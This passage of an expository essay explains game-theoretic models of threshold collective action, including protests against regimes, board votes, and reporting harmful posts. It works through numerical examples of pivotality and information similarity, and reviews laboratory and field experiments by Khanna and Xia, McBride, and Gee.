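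The peak moves to the right as the threshold rises, from p = 0 when the project needs one person to p = 1 when it needs all of them. With a low threshold, actions are therefore substitutes over a wide range of participation. Whether the players are in that range depends on how much participation they expect, which the threshold alone does not determine.

The hump also depends on everyone sharing the benefit equally. Basak and colleagues use a more general payoff table in which participants in a successful project may receive more than bystanders. The gain from joining is then the shared benefit times the chance of being pivotal, plus the participants' extra reward times the chance of success, minus the cost. The chance of success never falls when others join, so the extra reward pushes the game towards strategic complements. If the eleven people's shared benefit is 5 and participants in a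 successful project receive another 5, the gain peaks at about p = 0.46 instead of p = 0.3. If only participants receive anything, the gain never falls as p rises.

### Private costs

Many models of revolt take that last form. In these models, people are rewarded for having been part of a successful uprising, so their decisions to take part are always strategic complements. *Protest Puzzles* (Shadmehr 2021) instead treats success as a benefit to everyone and lets the burden of taking part vary from person to person.

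The model has N + 1 citizens, and a citizen is pivotal when exactly a share s of the other N revolt. Success is worth u(N) to every citizen. Each citizen's cost is the sum of a common part, which nobody observes, and a personal part. Citizens start with no information about the size of the common part, and each learns about it only from their own cost. Shadmehr looks for an equilibrium in which citizens revolt exactly when their cost is below some cutoff c*.

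The cutoff has a surprisingly simple formula. Consider a citizen whose cost is exactly c*. The others who revolt are those with lower costs, so this citizen is pivotal when exactly sN people have lower costs, which means holding one particular place in the ranking of all N + 1 citizens by cost. Because the citizen knows nothing about the common part beforehand, a cost of c* gives no hint of whether it is high or low compared with other people's. Each of the N + 1 places is equally likely, and the chance of being pivotal is 1/(N + 1). A citizen at the cutoff must be indifferent, so

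c* = u(N)/(N + 1)

With ten others, the chance is 1/11, or about 0.09. This is also the average height of the hump when every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

Shadmehr uses the formula to answer a paradox that Gordon Tullock posed in 1971. One person hardly affects a revolution, so why would anyone join at a cost to themselves? Suppose success is worth €1,000 to each person in a city of a million. Someone who cares only about their own €1,000 would join only if it cost them no more than about a tenth of a cent. But someone who also values each fellow citizen's gain at 1 per cent of their own has another €10 at stake for every other citizen. As the city grows, this total rises as fast as the chance of being pivotal falls, so the cutoff stays near €10.

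The formula assumes that a citizen who expects the others to use a cutoff will want to use one too. This assumption can fail, as it can under strong substitutes in Morris and Shin's model, because a citizen with a low cost expects many others to contribute and may therefore choose not to.

Shadmehr gives an example with 100 other citizens, of whom 75 must revolt, and a cutoff of 1. When personal costs vary little (a standard deviation of 0.25), the expected benefit of revolting is about 1.1 for a citizen with a cost of 0.7 and about 0.13 for one with a cost of 0.3. Only the first revolts, so the cutoff rule fails. If the standard deviation is 0.4, a citizen's own cost is a weaker clue to other people's, so the expected benefit at a cost of 0.3 rises to about 0.7 and the rule works again. Making costs independent would remove the problem, but citizens of a large society could then predict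 turnout almost exactly. Shadmehr finds that people with positive costs would then take part only under assumptions that are hard to justify, including a value of success that grows with the square root of the population.

### Modest and ambitious goals

Shadmehr labels the actions by how the citizen at the equilibrium cutoff responds when all the other citizens raise their cutoff slightly. In a large population where personal costs follow a bell-shaped distribution, that citizen becomes less willing to revolt if success needs fewer than half of the citizens, so actions are substitutes. If success needs more than half, the citizen becomes more willing, so actions are complements. For other single-peaked distributions of costs, the dividing line may not be one half.

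By the ranking argument, a citizen at the cutoff initially considers every level of turnout equally likely. When the others raise their cutoff, high turnouts become more likely and low ones less likely. If the project needs only a low turnout to succeed, the citizen is then less likely to be pivotal.

A project may need few contributors because the regime is weak or because the goal is modest, such as keeping a movement alive. Shadmehr uses this to explain why students in a Hong Kong experiment became less likely to protest when they learned that others were more likely to protest. Shadmehr contrasts their case with the months before the Iranian Revolution of 1979. The explanation fits, but the model's threshold is a precise share of the population, and it is hard to say what share a movement needs to survive.

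Under these assumptions, the cutoff u(N)/(N + 1) does not depend on how many people success requires, so the same people revolt against a strong regime as against a weak one, and the strong regime is more likely to survive. Shadmehr shows that this can reverse if citizens start with some idea of the common part of the cost. In one example, that part averages zero and the cutoff is above 1, so a citizen at the cutoff suspects that most others have lower costs and will turn out. If success requires few people, this citizen is not needed, but if it requires more, joining becomes worthwhile.

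In that example, raising the required share from 60 to 80 per cent raises the cutoff from about 1.15 to 1.65 and the regime's chance of falling from about 84 to 87 per cent. The effect is small and occurs only for some parameter values, but it contradicts the natural assumption that a regime becomes safer when more people are needed to overthrow it.

### Why easy projects can fail

*The Difficulty of Easy Projects* (Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2021) shows that a sufficiently valuable project is more likely to succeed if it requires more contributors, provided that costs are independent and follow standard distributions.

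A project for two neighbours illustrates the result. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of being happy to contribute for nothing, and otherwise has a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Chance of success | One contributor is enough | Both must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Project worth 0.5 to each | 61% | 3% |
| Project worth 2 to each | 90% | 100% |

When the project is worth 2 and needs only one contributor, each neighbour contributes if their cost is below about 0.64. This happens 68 per cent of the time, so there is a 10 per cent chance that neither contributes. If the project needs both, neither can leave it to the other. A one-in-ten chance of a willing partner is enough to bring in anyone with a cost below 0.2. This raises the probability that a partner contributes to 0.28, which brings in anyone with a cost below 0.56, and one more step brings in everybody.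 When the project is worth only 0.5, this process stops almost at once, and the project is far more likely to succeed if it needs only one contributor.

For larger groups, Dziuda and colleagues prove that slack, the number of people a project can do without, is what matters when the project is valuable. High value brings expected participation close to the whole group. If the project has any slack, participation is well past the peak of the hump, in the range where actions are substitutes. Reducing the slack moves the peak closer to expected turnout, and each person becomes more likely to matter.

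The result reverses if very high costs are common enough. Dziuda and colleagues show that this happens if the distribution of costs has a fatter tail than the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. A project that needs everyone then depends on the person with the highest cost, which may be enormous. Slack becomes valuable because others can contribute in that person's place.

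They also warn that a government grant for part of a project can lower its chance of success by reducing the number of private contributors needed. In the project worth 2, the chance would fall from 100 to 90 per cent if the government paid one neighbour's share.

### Labels that hold near an equilibrium

The two labels are defensible if they describe what happens near an equilibrium, which is how Shadmehr reads them. People usually ask about modest changes, such as whether a report of slightly higher turnout will bring more people out or keep them at home. The answer depends on the slope of the gain at the equilibrium, even if the slope has the opposite sign at a turnout nobody expects.

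This defence works for small changes. In the eleven-person project, substitutes is a fair description of the equilibrium at 0.42. If people hear that the others will each join with probability 0.35, joining becomes more attractive, as expected with substitutes. But if they hear that the probability is only 0.1, their chance of being pivotal falls to 0.06 and they don't join. Someone who had measured only the response to the first report would wrongly expect them to join after the second.

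A local label also does not guarantee a highest and a lowest equilibrium in cutoff strategies, because that result requires complements over the whole range of participation. Basak and colleagues make this point about collective action in general, arguing that the standard tools do not apply because the best response rises and falls. We also cannot infer the effect of a change in the threshold from the slope at one equilibrium, because a new threshold moves the hump in the best response.

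In all the models so far, everyone decides at the same time. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) lets people with private costs choose when to commit, which gives them a reason to wait and see what others do. Rouillon (2017) reports earlier findings that contributions become strategic complements when people contribute over time to a good that needs a fixed total, and that this partly offsets free-riding. The eleven-person project suggests why. Someone who sees two people commit, and expects nobody else to, has no reason to join, but once a third person commits, the observer's own contribution would be decisive.

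## Two groups deciding whether to protest

Each of the eleven people in the threshold project decided individually. But people who might protest often get the same news as others who read their newspaper or belong to their union, and they expect those others to react as they do. Basak and colleagues build this into the main model of their 2026 article, which has two groups, such as the opponents of a regime in two cities. Everyone in a group receives the same signal, and nobody sees the other group's signal.

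If changing the regime is worthwhile, success is worth 1 to every member of both groups, including those who stayed at home. Otherwise, it is worth nothing to anyone. Each protester loses c in either case, and the regime falls if at least n + 1 people protest. Nobody knows exactly how large either group is, and in the general version nobody knows n either.

### When one more protester matters

A person is pivotal if exactly n others protest. In the basic model everyone in a group follows the same rule without randomising, so a group turns out as a whole or stays at home as a whole. The chance of being pivotal then depends on which groups turn out:

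- piv(both) is a member's chance when both groups protest.
- piv(own) is a member's chance when only that member's group protests.
- piv(other) is the chance for a member whose own group stays at home while the other group protests.

If neither group protests, a lone protester achieves nothing, as long as n is at least 1.

Suppose a member's signal makes her think that change is worthwhile with probability μ. Let r be the probability, in her view, that the other group protests if change is worthwhile. If her own group is supposed to protest, she goes along with it when

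μ × [r × piv(both) + (1 − r) × piv(own)] ≥ c

If her group is supposed to stay at home, she does so when

μ × r × piv(other) ≤ c

At every signal, an equilibrium has to meet one condition for each group that protests and another for each group that stays home. The conditions differ because a member of a protesting group can count on her own group being there, while a member of a group that stays home would be joining only the other group's protesters, or protesting alone if that group stays home too.

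Suppose each group's size follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. With this distribution, a member expects ten others in her own group and ten people in the other, so piv(own) and piv(other) are equal. If she expects m others to protest, the chance that exactly n do is e^(−m)mⁿ/n!.

| Chance of being pivotal | n = 12 | n = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Own group protests, other stays at home | 0.095 | 0.013 |
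| Own group protests, other protests too | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| Own group stays at home, other does too | 0 | 0 |
| Own group stays at home, other protests | 0.095 | 0.013 |

If a protest needs 12 other participants to succeed, one group alone comes close to that number and both together usually exceed it, so a participant's chance of being pivotal falls from 0.095 to 0.018 when the other group joins. If it needs 17 others, one group alone usually falls well short, and the chance rises from 0.013 to 0.076 when the other group joins.

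### Encouragement and discouragement

Basak and colleagues call the setting an encouragement environment if piv(both) is greater than piv(own), and a discouragement environment if it is smaller. In the Poisson case, doubling the expected crowd from N to 2N multiplies the chance of being pivotal by 2ⁿe^(−N). This factor is greater than 1 exactly when n is greater than N/ln 2, or about 1.44N. With groups averaging 10 people, the threshold is 14.4, so regimes that can withstand 15 or more other protesters create encouragement environments, and weaker regimes create discouragement environments.

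The formula is less useful for large crowds than for groups of ten. If each group had about 1,000 members and everyone knew that success required 1,500 others, nobody would have any real chance of being pivotal, whichever groups came. This is one reason to assume that people are unsure of n. If they are very unsure, piv(own) is roughly the probability that the regime's breaking point equals the size of one group, and piv(both) is roughly the probability that it equals the size of two. The environment is then one of encouragement if people think the regime is more likely to break at exactly 2,000 than at exactly 1,000.

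"Discouragement" does not mean the same thing as strategic substitutes, as the last two rows of the table show. When n is 12, a member whose group stays at home has no chance of being pivotal if the other group also stays at home, and a chance of 0.095 if the other group protests. The other group's protest therefore encourages someone who was going to stay at home, even though it discourages a participant. Basak and colleagues also point this out, and define the two environments by the participants' incentives alone.

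An encouragement environment does not have strategic complements over every range either. The definition requires only that a participant's incentive be greater when the whole second group participates than when none of it does. These are two points on the hump from the eleven-person project, and when n is 17 the peak lies between them. Her chance of being pivotal is 0.013 when she expects 10 others, about 0.096 when she expects 17, and 0.076 when she expects 20. If seven of the second group's ten members were coming anyway, the last three would make her less likely to be pivotal.

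### What makes information more similar

The two environments matter because they predict what happens when the groups' information becomes more alike. By definition, greater similarity changes only a member's beliefs about the other group's signal and leaves each signal's accuracy the same, as with Abe and Bob's shared reports. Whatever signal she has seen, she must think it at least as likely as before that the other group saw the same one, and no more likely than before that it saw any particular different one.

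Basak and colleagues call this ordering "concentration along the diagonal". The diagonal is that of a table of joint probabilities, with one group's signals as rows and the other's as columns, and it contains the cells where the signals match. Information becomes more similar when, for some pair of signals, an equal small amount of probability moves out of each of the two cells where the groups receive different signals and into each of the two cells where they receive the same one. Row and column totals stay the same, so neither group's signal becomes more accurate. This happens, for instance, if two cities that used to watch separate news programmes sometimes watch the same one.

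*Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows that correlation can be a misleading measure of how similar two groups' information is. Suppose each group's report about a regime is mild, bad or damning, each with probability one third, and the two reports are independent. Now suppose that the chance of one group reading a mild report while the other reads a damning one is halved, the chance of both reading a bad report falls to zero, and the freed probability is split equally among the pairs of reports that are one step apart. If the reports are scored from 1 (mild) to 3 (damning), their correlation rises from 0 to about 0.17. But a group with a bad report now knows that the other group's report is different. If each group protests after a bad or damning report, a group with a bad report now thinks the other will protest with probability 1/2, down from 2/3.

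Concentration along the diagonal is a demanding standard that cannot rank many pairs of situations. Basak and colleagues also define a weaker version for signals that have a natural order. It requires only that a member think the other group's signal at least as likely as before to fall in any range that includes her own. Two cities whose news moves from "far apart" to "close but not identical" can count as more similar under this version. The weaker version is enough for the main result about encouragement environments, given a mild condition on the signals. In discouragement environments, it is enough only under the assumption that groups use cutoff strategies, and the equilibrium with the highest turnout may not involve such strategies.

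### More similar reports, larger or smaller protests

Suppose success adds 100 to each person's payoff if change is worthwhile, and protesting subtracts 4.8 from the protester's payoff. Change is worthwhile half the time. Each group has an even chance of receiving a damning report about the regime if change is worthwhile, and no chance otherwise. A group with a report therefore knows that change is worthwhile. A group without one puts the probability at a third, which is too low for its members to protest, whatever they expect others to do.

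The remaining question is whether people with a damning report will protest if everyone else with such a report does. If the reports are independent, r is 0.5. If both groups read the same source half the time, r is 0.75.

| Gain from protesting after a damning report | n = 12 | n = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reports (r = 0.5) | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| More similar reports (r = 0.75) | −1.1 | 1.2 |

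People protest against the weaker regime when their reports are independent, but not when the reports are more similar. They protest against the stronger regime only when the reports are more similar. The same pattern held for Abe and Bob, with q in place of n.

Basak and colleagues show that in any encouragement environment, more similar information never lowers the highest expected turnout that an equilibrium can produce in the state where change is worthwhile. The first of the proof's two steps shows that both groups respond to the same signals in the equilibrium with the highest turnout. If they did not, each group could also protest at the signals that bring out the other, and everyone would still want to go because a second group encourages participants. Adding any further signals at which someone would then want to join leads to a larger equilibrium in which the groups behave alike.

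The second step is to show that this equilibrium survives when the groups' information becomes more similar. A member whose signal leads her to protest in equilibrium now thinks the other group is more likely to protest too, so she has more reason to do so. A member whose signal leads her to stay at home thinks the other group is less likely to protest, so she is less tempted to join. Both equilibrium conditions therefore become easier to meet. Turnout stays the same because, under a fixed rule, it depends only on how often each group sees each signal, and this has not changed.

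The argument relies on piv(other) being no larger than the greater of piv(both) and piv(own). This holds in the Poisson case but can fail when group sizes are known. For example, if each group has exactly ten members and success takes eleven participants, a person is pivotal only when exactly ten others take part. When her own group protests, nine others take part, or nineteen if the other group joins, so she is never pivotal. When only the other group protests, exactly ten others take part, so she is pivotal.

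In discouragement environments, the result is reversed but weaker. If the original situation meets a requirement called condition M, more similar information cannot raise the highest equilibrium turnout and may lower it.

The weaker regime in the example meets this condition. When r rises to 0.75, the rule of protesting after every damning report fails, and a single group protesting alone is not an equilibrium either, although one colleague could carry on alone in Abe and Bob's project. Members of the protesting group would be willing to continue, since being pivotal with probability 0.095 is worth about 9.5 to each of them. But a member of the other group who has also read a damning report thinks the first group will protest with probability 0.75, so joining brings her an expected benefit of about 7.1 at a cost of 4.8. She joins, and so does everyone else in her position, which brings back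 the rule that has just failed. If people do not randomise, the only equilibrium left is one in which nobody protests.

### Condition M

A plan specifies which signals bring out which group. Condition M requires every plan that would bring out more people than the best equilibrium to fail in at least one of two ways. Either some member would refuse to protest after seeing a signal meant to bring out both groups, or some member would protest after seeing a signal meant to bring out only the other group. Greater similarity makes both problems worse, because a member who has seen the signal thinks it more likely that the other group has seen it too. A plan that failed with less similarity therefore still fails.

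The condition excludes plans that fail only because someone wants to join the protest after a signal at which both groups are supposed to stay home. When the groups' information is more similar, that person thinks the other group is more likely to be at home too, and so is less inclined to join. This may make a larger protest possible.

In an example adapted from the supplement by Basak and colleagues, two groups average 15 people each. A protester needs 20 others to join for the protest to succeed, success is worth 100, and protesting costs 0.9. After a mild, bad or damning report, a group puts the probability that change is worthwhile at about 0.29, 0.46 or 0.90, respectively. If change is worthwhile, these reports arrive 25, 30 and 45 per cent of the time. A participant's chance of being pivotal is 0.042 if only one group protests and 0.013 if both do, so this is a discouragement environment.

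With independent reports, the groups protest only after damning ones. They would also be willing to protest after bad ones, but then each group would turn out 75 per cent of the time. That would give a person with a mild report an expected benefit of 0.92 from joining, just above the cost. The plan therefore fails, because people with mild reports, who were supposed to stay at home, would protest too.

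If mild and bad reports become slightly more likely to coincide, a person with a mild report expects the other group to protest 73 per cent of the time. Her expected benefit falls just below 0.90, so she stays at home. People with bad reports still find it worth going, and expected turnout rises from 13.5 to 22.5. If the reports became identical, a person with a bad report would expect a benefit of only 0.62, and turnout would return to 13.5. Turnout is highest at an intermediate degree of similarity, which one would not expect from either "substitutes" or "discouragement".

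Condition M is awkward to use because it refers to the equilibrium and not just to payoffs and beliefs. A simpler test is whether it is an equilibrium for both groups to protest at every signal at which a group would be willing to protest alone. If so, Condition M holds, and no larger protest is possible under any degree of similarity, because participants in a discouragement environment are never more willing to protest than when they are alone. The example with 12 others passes this test.

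### People who randomise

The collapse to zero turnout depends on the assumption that people do not randomise. If each person with a damning report can instead protest with some probability, then against the weaker regime, with r at 0.75, there is an equilibrium in which each protests with a probability of about 0.88. If change is worthwhile, expected turnout then falls from 10 to 8.8 as the reports become more similar, rather than to 0. The direction agrees with the theorem, but the effect is far smaller.

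Randomising also changes the result against the stronger regime. With independent reports, full turnout after damning reports is not worthwhile, because 20 others is past the peak of the hump. If each person with such a report goes with probability of about 0.94, the two groups' combined turnout is slightly lower, so each person is slightly more likely to matter and the expected benefit just equals the cost. More similar reports then raise expected turnout from 9.4 to 10, rather than from 0 to 10 as in the calculation without randomising.

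With more than two signals, even the direction of the effect is uncertain in a discouragement environment. Suppose people always protest after damning reports, never after mild ones, and randomise after bad ones. If the two groups' bad reports now coincide more often, the effect depends on which cases these coincidences replace. If the other group would have had a mild report, people with bad reports expect more company and protest less often. If it would have had a damning report, they expect less company and may protest more often.

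### Press freedom

Basak and colleagues apply the model to governments that restrict the press. People often learn of an unpopular policy anyway, from relatives or their own experience, but censorship makes them less confident that others have learned of it too. In the model, this makes people's information less similar without making it less accurate. A strong regime should therefore face smaller protests if it censors the press, and Basak and colleagues conclude that a weaker one may face larger protests.

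Larger protests do not necessarily make the weaker regime more likely to fall. When the two groups have more similar information, they turn out together more often but also stay at home together more often. The table shows how much this can matter in the example with 12 others. It gives the symmetric equilibrium with the highest turnout, assuming that people can randomise and that change is worthwhile.

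| Reports (n = 12) | Expected turnout | Chance that the regime falls |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 34% |
| More similar (r = 0.75) | 8.8 | 36% |
| Identical | 8.6 | 44% |

One group alone succeeds about 21 per cent of the time, and two together succeed far more than twice as often. Protesting on the same days therefore raises the chance of success by more than the lower turnout reduces it. In this example, a weak government that censored the press would face larger protests on average but be slightly safer. A government that cares about survival might reasonably ignore the prediction about turnout.

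The application also depends on who gains from success. If only participants benefit, Basak and colleagues show that more similar information never reduces the highest equilibrium turnout, however weak the regime. If nonparticipants also benefit and participants receive only a small extra reward, turnout can still fall.

The harm done by a mistaken revolution also matters. In the basic model, removing a good government does no harm, so the similarity of the groups' information matters only when change is worthwhile. If it does do harm, a potential protester also worries about being pivotal when the government is good. Basak and colleagues find that more similar information about good governments then lowers turnout in encouragement environments and raises it in discouragement environments, provided that those who stay at home would do so anyway. These effects are the opposite of those under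 bad governments. A free press makes information more similar under both kinds of government, so its two effects on turnout work in opposite directions.

### Committees and more than two groups

The two environments cover every case only when there are two groups. Suppose there are three groups averaging 10 people each, and a protest needs 22 others to join. A participant's chance of being pivotal is 0.0004 if her group is alone, 0.077 if one other group joins and 0.026 if both do. She is therefore more willing to protest when a second group joins hers, but less willing with three groups than with two. The effect of the groups having more similar information depends on which combinations of groups become more common.

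Committees raise the same difficulty, since each member has their own information. *#change* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2023), an early draft of the article, describes a company board deciding whether to replace its chief executive. Members vote openly, and those who vote for replacement risk retaliation from management.

Suppose the board has five members. If the chief executive is incompetent, each member has an even chance of having seen evidence of it, and only members who have seen evidence consider voting for replacement. Compare a diverse board, whose experiences are independent, with one whose members have a one-in-five chance of all having had the same experience. A member who has seen evidence of incompetence estimates how many of the other four have seen it too:

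| Others who have seen evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse board | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| More similar board | 5% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 25% |

If replacement requires a unanimous vote, more similar experiences raise a member's chance of being pivotal from 6 to 25 per cent. Under any less demanding rule, they lower that chance by a fifth. The effect reverses between four required votes and five in this example, but the threshold would differ if experiences were made more alike in other ways. More generally, diversity helps when each vote matters a lot and can hurt when each vote matters little.

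This affects which voting rule is best. Suppose that replacing an incompetent chief executive is worth 100 to each member and that voting for it costs 22, so a member votes for replacement only if their vote has at least a 22 per cent chance of being pivotal. The diverse board can use a two-vote rule, under which it removes an incompetent chief executive 81 per cent of the time. On the more similar board, nobody would vote under that rule because each member would leave it to the others. That board has to require at least three votes, and with a three-vote rule it removes an incompetent chief executive only half the time. But if a board's rule is already demanding enough, the draft's general result is that the board should relax it when its members become more alike.

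### Whether local labels are enough

For participants facing the weaker regime, a reader can set most of this aside by using the labels only for small changes near an equilibrium, as Shadmehr does. In the equilibrium with independent reports, a small rise in the chance that the other group protests makes these participants less willing to protest, so "substitutes" describes them well. The label also correctly predicts that more similar reports will reduce turnout.

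The same equilibrium contains people without damning reports, and a small rise in that chance makes them more willing to go. Applying the labels only to small changes does not remove this difference, because both kinds of people are responding to the same small change. The difference has no practical effect as long as the people at home are far from joining. In the example where condition M fails, they are about to join, and a label based on the participants gives the wrong direction for the change in turnout.

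Even for participants, the local label depends on which small change is considered. In the stronger regime with more similar reports, protesting after a damning report has an expected benefit of 6.0 and a cost of 4.8. If the chance that the other group protests rises from 0.75 to 0.8, the benefit rises to 6.3. If that chance stays the same but the other group's expected size rises from 10 to 12, the benefit falls to 4.2, and participants no longer want to protest. A participant who hears that "more people are likely to come" could take it to mean either change, and would respond to the first as a complement and to the second as a substitute.

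## Reporting harmful content: a laboratory test

Khanna and Xia (2026), in *Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action*, tested the main prediction of the two-group theory in a laboratory, where an experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest constant. The prediction is that more similar information lowers participation when success is easy and raises it when success is hard. Subjects in the experiment reported harmful posts instead of joining protests.

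In each round, the computer puts subjects into groups and gives each of them a signal about whether a post is likely to be harmful. Each subject then decides whether to pay to report it. The post comes down only if enough members report it, and removing a harmful post benefits the whole group, including members who did not report it. Subjects can therefore free-ride, but they also risk paying to report a post that stays up.

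### Changing similarity and the threshold separately

Similarity changes from round to round. The higher it is, the more likely group members are to receive the same signal rather than signals the computer draws independently. The accuracy of each signal stays the same, as the theory requires. Outside the laboratory, similarity and accuracy are hard to separate, because people who switch to a shared source of news usually become better or worse informed as well.

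The threshold regime is low, medium or high and changes only between sessions. The computer draws the actual thresholds within each session, so the number of reports needed for removal varies, but it tends to be relatively small in the low regime, intermediate in the medium one and large in the high one. Khanna and Xia added the medium regime to study the transition between the two cases in the theory.

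Because the same subjects play at several levels of similarity, differences between people can't explain the effect of similarity. But each subject plays under only one threshold regime, so comparisons between regimes depend on a small number of sessions.

Khanna and Xia's registered plan was to run 12 sessions of 48 people, four in each regime, for a total of 576 participants and 192 per regime. Over 20 rounds, the participants would make up to 11,520 decisions. Khanna and Xia registered the plan on 30 May 2026, six days after the trial's listed start date, and expected to run sessions until 30 September. Their paper came out on 28 July, so the sample behind its results may differ from the planned one.

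### Opposite effects

Khanna and Xia found that more similar information lowered reporting by 17 percentage points under an easy threshold and raised it by 34 points under a demanding one. They had predicted both directions in their registration, but for the easy threshold they wrote only that similarity "may" reduce reporting.

The subjects' average behaviour moved in the predicted directions, although the theory did not guarantee this. The theorems of Basak and colleagues concern the equilibrium with the highest participation, which people in a laboratory may not find, and the theorem for easy goals also needs an extra condition. The sizes of the two effects are harder to interpret because they depend on the costs, the rewards and how far similarity rose. Different choices of these could make either effect larger.

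### What subjects believed about their own importance

Before deciding whether to report, subjects predicted how the others in their group would behave, and they earned more if they predicted well. An experimenter can use these predictions to infer how likely subjects thought their own report was to be pivotal, and compare that with how often a report would have been pivotal.

Khanna and Xia found that subjects overestimated their chance of being pivotal in every regime. They looked separately at whether beliefs moved in the right direction when information became more similar. If the true chance rises from 13 to 41 per cent while a subject's estimate falls from 60 to 45, her estimate is too high both times and has moved in the wrong direction.

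Beliefs matched the real change only at intermediate thresholds. At easy thresholds, people mattered in a way they didn't notice, which Khanna and Xia call "unrecognized pivotality". They use "illusory pivotality" for the error at near-unanimous thresholds, where people felt needed but weren't.

Both mistakes can be expensive. Take an invented group of five in which everyone has seen a warning about a harmful post. Removing it is worth 10 to each member and a report costs 2, so reporting pays if the chance of being pivotal is above 20 per cent. Suppose that members learn that their signals are more similar than they had thought, and that this changes how likely each of them is to report, independently of the others:

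| Reports needed | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each member reports | 40% → 20% | 30% → 60% | 20% → 50% |
| True chance of being pivotal | 13% → 41% | 26% → 35% | 0.2% → 6% |
| Chance of removal | 92% → 67% | 16% → 68% | 0.03% → 3% |
| Group's total payoff | 42.1 → 31.6 | 5.2 → 28.1 | −2.0 → −3.4 |

When one report is enough, members report less often just as their reports become worth making. Each assumes that someone else will act, and a third of the time nobody reports. When all five must report, members report more often, although their chance of being pivotal stays well below 20 per cent. The group spends an extra 3 on reports and gains only about 1.5 from the extra removals. When three reports are needed, members are right to report more, and the group does much better.

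Khanna and Xia found the same pattern in welfare. Both kinds of mistaken response came with welfare losses, and greater participation led to more success and higher welfare only where beliefs moved with the true chance of being pivotal. A rise in reporting is therefore a poor measure of success on its own. Near unanimity, people may be paying for extra reports that mostly achieve nothing.

### Responding to pivotality without calculating it

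An older experiment suggests why the theory predicted the direction of subjects' behaviour even though they misjudged their importance so badly. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, an early version of *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, varied both the value of a shared good and how uncertain subjects were about the number of contributors it needed. McBride asked subjects what they expected others to contribute and calculated the chance of being pivotal that their answers implied.

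McBride's subjects contributed more when their contribution was more likely to be needed, but they did not follow the theory's rule of contributing once that chance exceeds the ratio of cost to value. People who behave like this can respond in the right direction to a change in the threshold while getting the probabilities wrong. They will respond in the wrong direction when their estimate of the chance that they are needed moves the wrong way, as it can at the extreme thresholds.

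The prediction was that a less certain threshold raises contributions only if the good is valuable enough. Contributions usually differed in the predicted direction, but not always. McBride also describes a 2001 experiment by Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport in which greater uncertainty could increase contributions when the average threshold was low, but reduced them when it was high. A possible reason is that people who expect their contributions to be unnecessary have more reason to contribute if the threshold might be higher than they thought, whereas people who face a high threshold already have reason to fear that the effort will fail.

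### Pivotal or popular

Beliefs about others can affect behaviour for reasons other than pivotality. Someone may report a post because many others have and she wants to do the same, or because their reports persuade her that it is harmful. *Pivotal or popular* (Gee, Kiyawat and colleagues, 2024) separated the desire to do what others do from pivotality in a laboratory experiment on charitable giving. A donor would add a matching gift if enough people gave. The experiment set each subject's belief about the chance of being pivotal in reaching that number, and varied it separately from the number of other people who gave.

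People whose gift was pivotal were more than twice as likely to donate, an increase of about 30 percentage points. The number of other donors did not affect whether people gave. This supports the pivotality explanation of Khanna and Xia's result, because people who simply liked joining in would be more willing to report whenever they expected others to, whatever the threshold.

A redundant donation is less wasteful than a redundant report because the charity still receives the money, and a pivotal donation also secures the matching gift. Some of the extra giving may therefore occur because a pivotal donation brings the charity more money, not because donors particularly want to make the difference themselves. The theory doesn't distinguish between these motives, but they could have different effects in a protest, where nobody can put a monetary value on what the pivotal participant achieves.

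Gee (2022), in the registry entry for *Pivotal or Popular*, sets out how the researchers took the idea into the field. Alumni of two educational charities learned that they belonged to a random group of ten, and that a donor would add a bonus ($50 at one charity and $500 at the other) if enough of the group gave. A few weeks later, those who had not yet given received one of four messages:

| | One of the ten has given | Two of the ten have given |
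|---|---|---|
| Goal already met | Goal is 1 | Goal is 2 |
| One gift short | Goal is 2 | Goal is 3 |

Within either column, the messages differ in how much a further gift matters, while the popularity of giving stays the same. The two messages with a goal of 2 are also an example of strategic substitutes, because the second gift makes a third unnecessary. With a goal of 3, the second gift would instead make the next one decisive. A control group received an ordinary request and a reminder.

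The registry entry also covers a university election in which groups of ten could win entry to a $50 raffle if enough members voted. It lists three field experiments with more than 34,000 people in total. The published article reports two, neither of which found a meaningful effect. The work ended in 2019 and Gee registered it in January 2022, so the entry is not a plan made in advance.

The null results have more than one possible explanation. The researchers could fix a subject's beliefs in the laboratory, but an email can go unread, and a reader may not believe it or may not care about a $50 bonus. The alumni who received the second message had also passed up the first request, so they were probably harder to persuade than the average person.

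The election messages also may not have changed how likely voters thought they were to be pivotal. Some voters read that one student in ten had voted in 2016, and that their group needed either one voter or two. The higher goal was supposed to make them feel more important. But if each of the other nine students votes with probability 0.1, the chance that none of them votes is about 39 per cent, and so is the chance that exactly one does. A voter who worked this out would find the same chance of being pivotal under both goals. The same holds for the messages that gave a past turnout of three in ten and set a goal of three or four, where the chance is about 27 per cent each time. Gee acknowledges that the researchers chose the messages for the feelings they might evoke and not for the probabilities. If voters didn't respond to them, that would therefore be only weak evidence against the idea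 that voters care about being pivotal.

In another study of giving, *Do beliefs about peers matter for donation matching?*, Gee and Schreck (2018) had more success. They noted that ordinary matching, where a third party adds a dollar for each dollar given, doesn't always raise donations. They suggested that people may expect others to use up the matching money, which would make their own gift less important. In their field and laboratory experiments, one of the matches that depended on reaching a threshold more than doubled the donation rate.

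### From the laboratory to a real website

Khanna and Xia's experiment shows that changing the threshold alone can reverse how people respond to similar information. Every regime had the same kind of task, the same kind of signals and the same kind of temptation to leave reporting to others. A researcher who had run only the low-threshold sessions might have concluded that shared information discourages reporting, while one who had run only the high-threshold sessions would have concluded the opposite.

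People who report posts on real websites may not think about whether they are pivotal, since they may not know whether the number of reports matters. The experiment makes thinking about pivotality unusually easy, because subjects know that the number of reports decides the outcome. They also predict the others' behaviour just before they choose, which may draw their attention to it.

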